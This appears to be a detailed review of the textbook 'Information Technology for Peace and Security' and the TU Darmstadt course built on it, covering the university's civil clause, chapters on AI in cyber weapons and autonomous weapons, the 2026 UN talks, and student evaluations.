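TU Darmstadt's Civil Clause (*Zivilklausel*) commits the university's research and teaching to peaceful, civilian purposes. By 2024, 76 German universities had adopted a similar clause, many of them without a procedure for applying it. Darmstadt adopted its clause in 2012 and agreed on a procedure in 2014. Researchers go through eight questions about their project. If the project raises concerns, the ethics committee votes on a recommendation to the university's administration.

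Suppose a team wants to write software that lets small drones search collapsed buildings for survivors. Its funding comes from a company that also sells to armed forces, and the contract lets the company withhold results of military interest.

| Question (shortened) | Answer for the rescue drone |
|---|---|
| 1. Is it basic research? | No, rescue services are supposed to use it |
| 2. Is the intent peaceful? | Yes |
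| 3. Does it serve a civilian purpose? | Yes |
| 4. If a military use is possible, does it go beyond protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defence? | Perhaps; soldiers could use it for reconnaissance, but also to find targets |
| 5. Does the design keep applications peaceful? | Partly; the team can specialise the software for rubble, but others could adapt it |
| 6. Is the funder military, or does it sell to the military? | Yes |
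| 7. Could the team become dependent on the funder? | Yes, if the company pays most of the salaries |
| 8. Can military secrecy delay or prevent publication? | Yes |

The fourth question is confusingly worded in English. It seems to tolerate some military purposes and to ask about anything beyond them.

This project would probably go to the ethics committee, mostly because of the last three answers. The team could solve that by dropping the secrecy clause and finding a public funder. But then the team would publish the software openly, and any army could download it. The procedure protects research from military influence better than it prevents military use of the results.

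Opposition to the clauses has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Critics had already complained that the clauses limit academic freedom and funding, and now add that they make it harder to equip Germany's armed forces. In the 2026 version, Riebe and colleagues move this dispute to the opening paragraph. They add that advisers in Germany and at the European level have questioned whether civilian and military research funding should stay separate. In 2024, Bavaria banned such clauses at its universities.

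The authors reply that the clauses do not stop all military-related research, but raise questions for discussion and restrict the influence of defence companies. That is a fair description of the Darmstadt questionnaire, but it is harder to reconcile with the clause itself, which requires research to "exclusively pursue peaceful goals".

### AI in cyber weapons

Reinhold and Reuter adapted chapter 16, *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons* (2024), from a text they published in 2022. Most of the chapter's sources date from 2018 to 2020.

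The chapter calls AI and cyber tools "natural siblings" because both are software. The people who make them need similar skills, and many cyber tools consist of interchangeable modules, so developers can add an AI component without rebuilding the tool. Training is cheap because developers can build whatever test environment they need inside a computer.

Reinhold and Reuter worry mainly that people will lose control of decisions. Networks produce more and more data while the time to react shrinks, so both attackers and defenders have reasons to automate. Eventually, one side's programs might fight the other's with nobody involved. The United States has added to this pressure since 2018 with a policy called "defend forward", under which its cyber forces are constantly active in the systems of potential adversaries. Reinhold and Reuter expect other states to copy it.

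The problem is made worse by opacity, because a machine learning system typically produces an answer without reasons that a person could check. An operator who officially makes the decision may simply accept the machine's suggestion when under time pressure. In a crisis, a government might be unable to explain to its opponent why its own system had acted, which would limit the use of a hotline between them.

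Researchers in *explainable AI* try to solve this by letting operators follow a system's reasoning as it happens or reconstruct it afterwards. Reinhold and Reuter dismiss both approaches as "mere theoretical concepts". That was too harsh even in 2022, when engineers already had working tools to estimate which inputs had most influenced a decision. Researchers have since made progress in studying how models work internally, though their methods are still imperfect. Reinhold and Reuter's narrower objection about time is stronger, because an explanation that takes a minute to read comes too late if a system has to respond within a second.

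By late 2026 attackers were using AI agents in real operations and AI was finding very large numbers of software flaws, so the chapter's treatment of AI-driven attacks as largely a future possibility is out of date. The chapter is mainly about states and their armed forces, but criminals can use cheap AI models too. Defenders also use AI to find and repair flaws, so it isn't obvious whether they or attackers will gain more in the long run. Secret stockpiles of flaws may lose value, because a flaw is less likely to stay secret for years when so many people can search for it with AI.

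Reinhold and Reuter argue that an AI system used to attribute an attack may identify the wrong culprit because of poor training, biased data or a false trail, and that an attacker who knew enough about the system could mislead it on purpose. But they also say that AI can recognise habits that a group of attackers doesn't know it has. So AI can give investigators useful leads, but a government would be reckless to retaliate on the basis of its analysis alone.

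The chapter's most original idea is an AI tool for verification that examines an item and reveals only whether it is a weapon. Reinhold and Reuter suggest it because states don't want inspectors to learn their secrets, so the opacity of AI would be an advantage. A *hash*, a long number calculated from the tool's software, would show if anyone had tampered with it. More modestly, AI could look for anomalies in the information that states exchange, or recognise altered copies of known weapon code.

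A hash can prove that nobody has changed the tool since the parties agreed on it, but not that the tool gives correct answers, and a state accused of cheating would surely demand reasons. In the outlook chapter, Reuter and colleagues call AI-aided verification "uncharted territory" with questionable long-term results. That caution still seems right, especially as there is no treaty on cyber weapons to verify.

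### Why armed forces want autonomy

Niklas Schoernig of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt wrote the chapter on unmanned systems. In the 2019 edition of *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, he argued that autonomy looks like a military advantage at first but will most likely destabilise international relations, and that traditional arms control has fallen behind. He has since developed the argument with Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich in a unit of an EU-funded online course, last revised in December 2025.

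In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, Schoernig and Sauer divide an attack into five steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it for attack and engaging it. Machines have long performed the first three. An autonomous weapon system also performs the last two without human intervention. Some of these weapons, such as the Phalanx gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, are decades old, and few people object to them.

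A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can detect or jam. The signal also takes time to travel, sometimes via satellite, and the operator needs time to think. An autonomous drone can operate without the link, which protects it from jamming. But Schoernig and Sauer consider speed the main motive for autonomy, because an autonomous weapon can beat one that has to wait for a human.

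The speed of these weapons also makes them dangerous. If two such systems meet in a crisis, they could escalate it before anyone has time to intervene. *Information Technology for Peace and Security* calls this a "flash war" and cites a presentation at the 2019 Dubai Airshow, where the US Air Force's chief of staff showed a simulated attack on a ship. A satellite found the ship, machines passed the data along, and the only human decision was to order a destroyer to fire. The presentation showed what the Air Force wanted rather than what it could do in battle. No flash war has been recorded, so the danger remains an inference. It is a reasonable one, since each side's incentive to react faster creates a small-scale security dilemma.

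Autonomous weapons also face legal and moral objections. Schoernig and Sauer say that machines can't yet reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, which often depends on social context, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when a machine gets it wrong. Better technology could weaken the first objection, but it would not affect the argument that letting a machine decide to kill even a lawful target violates human dignity.

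### Why counting fails

Limits on the number of weapons don't work if the difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one lies in its software. Two drones can look identical even if a human chooses the targets for only one of them, and an update could remove the need for that human. The parts are mostly civilian products, so inspectors can't watch for rare materials either. Schoernig and Sauer estimate that more than 100 countries have military drones, and think it has become almost impossible to keep track of who has bought which.

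They would therefore regulate how people use autonomy. Under the proposal they find most promising, states would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can control, and require "meaningful human control" over the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon may operate. This suits the technology better than counting, but it is harder to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an operator thought about a target or just pressed a button.

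### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The convention bans blinding laser weapons, but armed forces could easily do without those. Schoernig and Sauer point out that many governments consider autonomy as important as the combustion engine, and some compare it to gunpowder and nuclear weapons. Voluntary rules are easier to agree on. By February 2025, 58 states had endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military AI, whose provisions include the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

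In the outlook chapter, Reuter and colleagues wrote that it was "yet to be seen" whether states would agree on a treaty, a norm or a weaker code of conduct. The convention's review conference in November 2026 didn't settle the matter. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported such an instrument midway through the conference. But the conference opened no treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

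Government experts will continue drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The 98 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s. They would not need Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind Russia or any other military power that stayed out.

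## Use in teaching and reception

Reuter's group developed the textbook alongside the Darmstadt course of the same name. The first lecture took place on 16 October 2018, according to PEASEC's *Vorlesungsstart "Informationstechnologie für Frieden und Sicherheit"* (2018). The first edition came out five months later, when the semester was almost over. Reuter, Riebe and colleagues (2022) described the course's first four winters, up to 2021/22, in *Zur Schnittmenge von Informatik mit Friedens- und Sicherheitsforschung*. They translated this article as chapter 21 of the second edition but added no figures from later years.

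Between 50 and 150 students attend the lecture at TU Darmstadt. Students of computer science, IT security and information systems take it as an elective. Others come from a master's programme in international studies and peace and conflict research, on which the university works with Goethe University Frankfurt. On the course page for winter 2021/22, TU Darmstadt asks for basic knowledge of only one relevant field, such as computer science or peace research, and lists Reuter's book as the only reading.

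Lectures and exercises alternate weekly, in sessions of about three hours. The format combines reading a text before class, familiar to peace and conflict students, with the exercise sheets familiar to computer science students, so each group has to get used to the other's practice.

The lectures follow the order of the book's parts. For the second edition, Reuter and colleagues cover the parts on infrastructures and AI, five chapters in total, in one lecture. This is odd because the edition gave AI its own part. PEASEC (2024) announced in its end-of-year message that the lecture would use the new edition in the following summer semester, so the team planned to move the course out of the winter.

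### From the reading to the exam

Anonymous student notes titled *Informationstechnologie für Frieden und Sicherheit* (2019) record how the course worked in its second year. One student wrote them, but they include the questions the teachers set and fit the published description.

In the unit on information warfare, students first read chapter 4, in which Ruhmann and Bernhardt compare American, Russian and Chinese military doctrine. They could download the book for free. The teachers then went through the material in the lecture and discussed it with the class. Computer science students tended to contribute more on technical points, and peace and conflict students more on security policy.

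The exercise sheet then asked students to summarise the doctrine of the US armed forces and compare it with Russia's and China's. Students prepared their answers in advance, and the first three sheets that winter were due at 11:59 p.m. the day before a class. Some students presented their answers with PowerPoint slides, which the teachers commented on and put online. On 12 November 2019 the class also worked in groups on how cyber war differs from information war.

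The written exam consists of several tasks built like small case studies. Students have to discuss them in the correct technical terms and refer to real incidents, treaties or technical methods. Anyone who has presented twice during the semester gets a bonus. Students can also earn points by writing a quiz about the previous session or recording a video on a topic that the exam doesn't cover. The exercises are meant as practice for the exam, and a student noted in January that the class should get used to this type of question.

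That January class, on attribution, covered a legal problem that better forensics can't solve. Governments often leave hacking to outsiders. In Nicaragua's 1980s case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for an armed group's violations only if it controlled the operations in question. Investigators may therefore be able to identify the hackers and still have no legal case against the government behind them.

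None of this requires programming. Another exercise question asks students to compare the "walled fortress" approach to security, which relies on one strong outer barrier, with defence in depth, which uses several layers, and to relate both to resilience. Students can answer it well without having configured a firewall.

Reuter and colleagues call this a "middle" level of abstraction. They argue that computer scientists have little use for grand theories of international relations, and that specialised technical knowledge doesn't help peace researchers much either. This level is sensible for a mixed class, but students taught at it probably couldn't judge whether a particular verification scheme, such as a tamper-proof log of network traffic, would work, even though they could explain why cyber weapons are hard to verify.

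Students often choose the exercise questions closest to what they already know and then explain the answers to everyone else. The teachers think this helps students from each discipline understand and respect the other. It also lets students avoid their weaker half of the subject until the exam, where their specialisation no longer helps them.

The teachers use current cases, which date quickly. In autumn 2019, one exercise asked why the dual-use problem is especially pressing for computer science. The student's notes used the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had published only in a reduced version because it feared abuse. OpenAI released the full model about a week after the exercise was due. Reuter and colleagues acknowledge that the book also dates quickly and say it will need further editions. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they held extra discussions over Zoom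 without waiting for a new edition.

The pandemic changed the course more than other current events did. Students were more reluctant to speak in the online lecture, so the teachers added quizzes and questions that students could answer in the chat. In the exercises, they initially drew lots to form small groups, which worked on a task for 60 to 80 minutes. Two of the groups then presented their results.

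### The students' verdict

Each winter, students could fill in the university's standard questionnaire. The teachers report 87 forms for the lecture and 98 for the exercise. On a scale where 1 is the best grade, the lecture's overall grade ranged from 1.67 to 1.89 depending on the year, and the exercise's from 1.88 to 2.23. The grades for the teacher were better than either, at 1.2 to 1.47.

These are good grades, but they come from a minority of the students. The four classes had 50 to 150 students each. If the smallest had about 50 and the largest about 150, there were about 300 to 500 students in total, and the 87 forms came from about 17 to 29 percent of them. Students who had stopped coming were probably the least likely to fill in a form.

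The teachers evaluated their own course, and their questionnaire measured satisfaction rather than learning, which is a bigger problem than the response rate. They didn't report exam results, the obvious evidence of what students learned. They also didn't compare the grades students gave the course with those for other Darmstadt courses, so it is hard to tell whether 1.7 is unusual there. They didn't separate the answers by degree programme either, although the students' complaints seem to depend a good deal on their subject.

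Some students wanted less about society and more about technology. Others resisted the technical topics, and one asked for "less cyber". A course can be too shallow for both groups, so these opposite complaints don't show that the teachers got the balance right. Reuter and colleagues concede that students don't always like the lack of specialisation.

One student found the lecture almost impossible to follow without having read the book first. In the German article, the teachers reply that they had provided the book and required students to read it. That is a fair answer, but it suggests that the lecture relies on the book for much of the explanation. The book is in English while the lecture is held in German, which students also suggested changing. The teachers suspect that this complaint reflects how little practice computer science students have in reading English texts.

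Students mostly praised the friendly atmosphere, the quizzes and the repetition. One liked that everyone went over the material three times, in the book, the lecture and the exercise. Another wrote that computer science degrees otherwise neglect the topic. In 2024, PEASEC introduced a course called "Computer Science and Society" that is compulsory for all bachelor's students of computer science at Darmstadt, so it also reaches those who would not choose an elective on peace.

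Year after year, computer science students remarked that this was their first course without a "right or wrong". The teachers welcome the remark as a sign that the students had broadened their perspective. They also think it reflects a misunderstanding, because social scientists work systematically too, and they admit that an introductory course usually couldn't clear this up entirely.

Some answers in the course are wrong. In the group work on cyber war, the student who took the 2019 notes correctly observed that an information war is possible without a cyber war, for instance through newspapers, but concluded from this that information war can be a part of cyber war. Ruhmann and Bernhardt's chapter describes the reverse, with hacking as one of several means of information warfare. Even a perfect response to the questionnaire would not have revealed this mistake, though one student's mistake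 is weak evidence about the whole class.

### Reviews and use elsewhere

Marion Birch, an honorary lecturer at University College London's Institute for Global Health, reviewed the first edition in *Medicine, Conflict and Survival*, which she co-edits. According to PEASEC's *Rezension zum Lehrbuch 'Information Technology for Peace and Security'*, she wrote in March 2020 that people should "definitely" buy it as a textbook, and just as definitely if they are not learning about IT, because not everyone can be an expert in such a fast-moving area, but everyone needs to understand as far as possible what has to be done. The publisher's page for the book carries the same passage, which contains no criticism.

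Since Birch comes from global health, her recommendation is good evidence that readers outside computer science can benefit from the book. It is weaker evidence that the technical chapters are accurate, a question that a specialist in cyber security or arms control could judge better.

The other review appeared in issue 4/2019 of *FIfF-Kommunikation*. Reuter (2020) announced it in *Rezension zu Information Technology for Peace and Security in FIfF-Kommunkation erschienen*. The magazine belongs to FIfF, a society of computer scientists whose campaign against cyber weapons Reinhold and Reuter discuss in the book. According to *New Enterprises. Hightech and Its Alternatives in West-Berlin*, FIfF started in Bonn in June 1984 and was open to anyone who wanted to help destroy the link between computing and the military. By early 1987 it had almost 650 members in 13 regional groups.

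FIfF also has personal ties to the book. An early list of authors for *Information Technology for Peace and Security* gives FIfF as the affiliation of Ruhmann and Bernhardt, although the second edition lists Ruhmann at a university of applied sciences in Brandenburg. When FIfF turned 40, Reuter and ten co-authors contributed an article about their group's work, *Informatik für den Frieden* (2024), to its magazine. These ties don't mean that the reviewer was lenient, but a review in FIfF's magazine can't show how the book was received by people who don't already share its aims.

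It is unclear how widely other universities use *Information Technology for Peace and Security* or how often researchers cite it, because no review of the second edition and no course outside Darmstadt that assigns the book has been found. A notice of the book on the website The Living Library only reprints the publisher's description.

Reuter and colleagues suggest that a university department without a specialist in the field could base a course on the book and invite guest experts for current topics. Most German universities would have to do it this way, because the country has very few professorships in scientific and technical peace research. In 2019, the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises the federal and state governments, urgently recommended strengthening the field. A course taught by people who did not write the textbook would also test it better, because several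 of its authors taught the Darmstadt students, who could ask them about anything the book left unclear.
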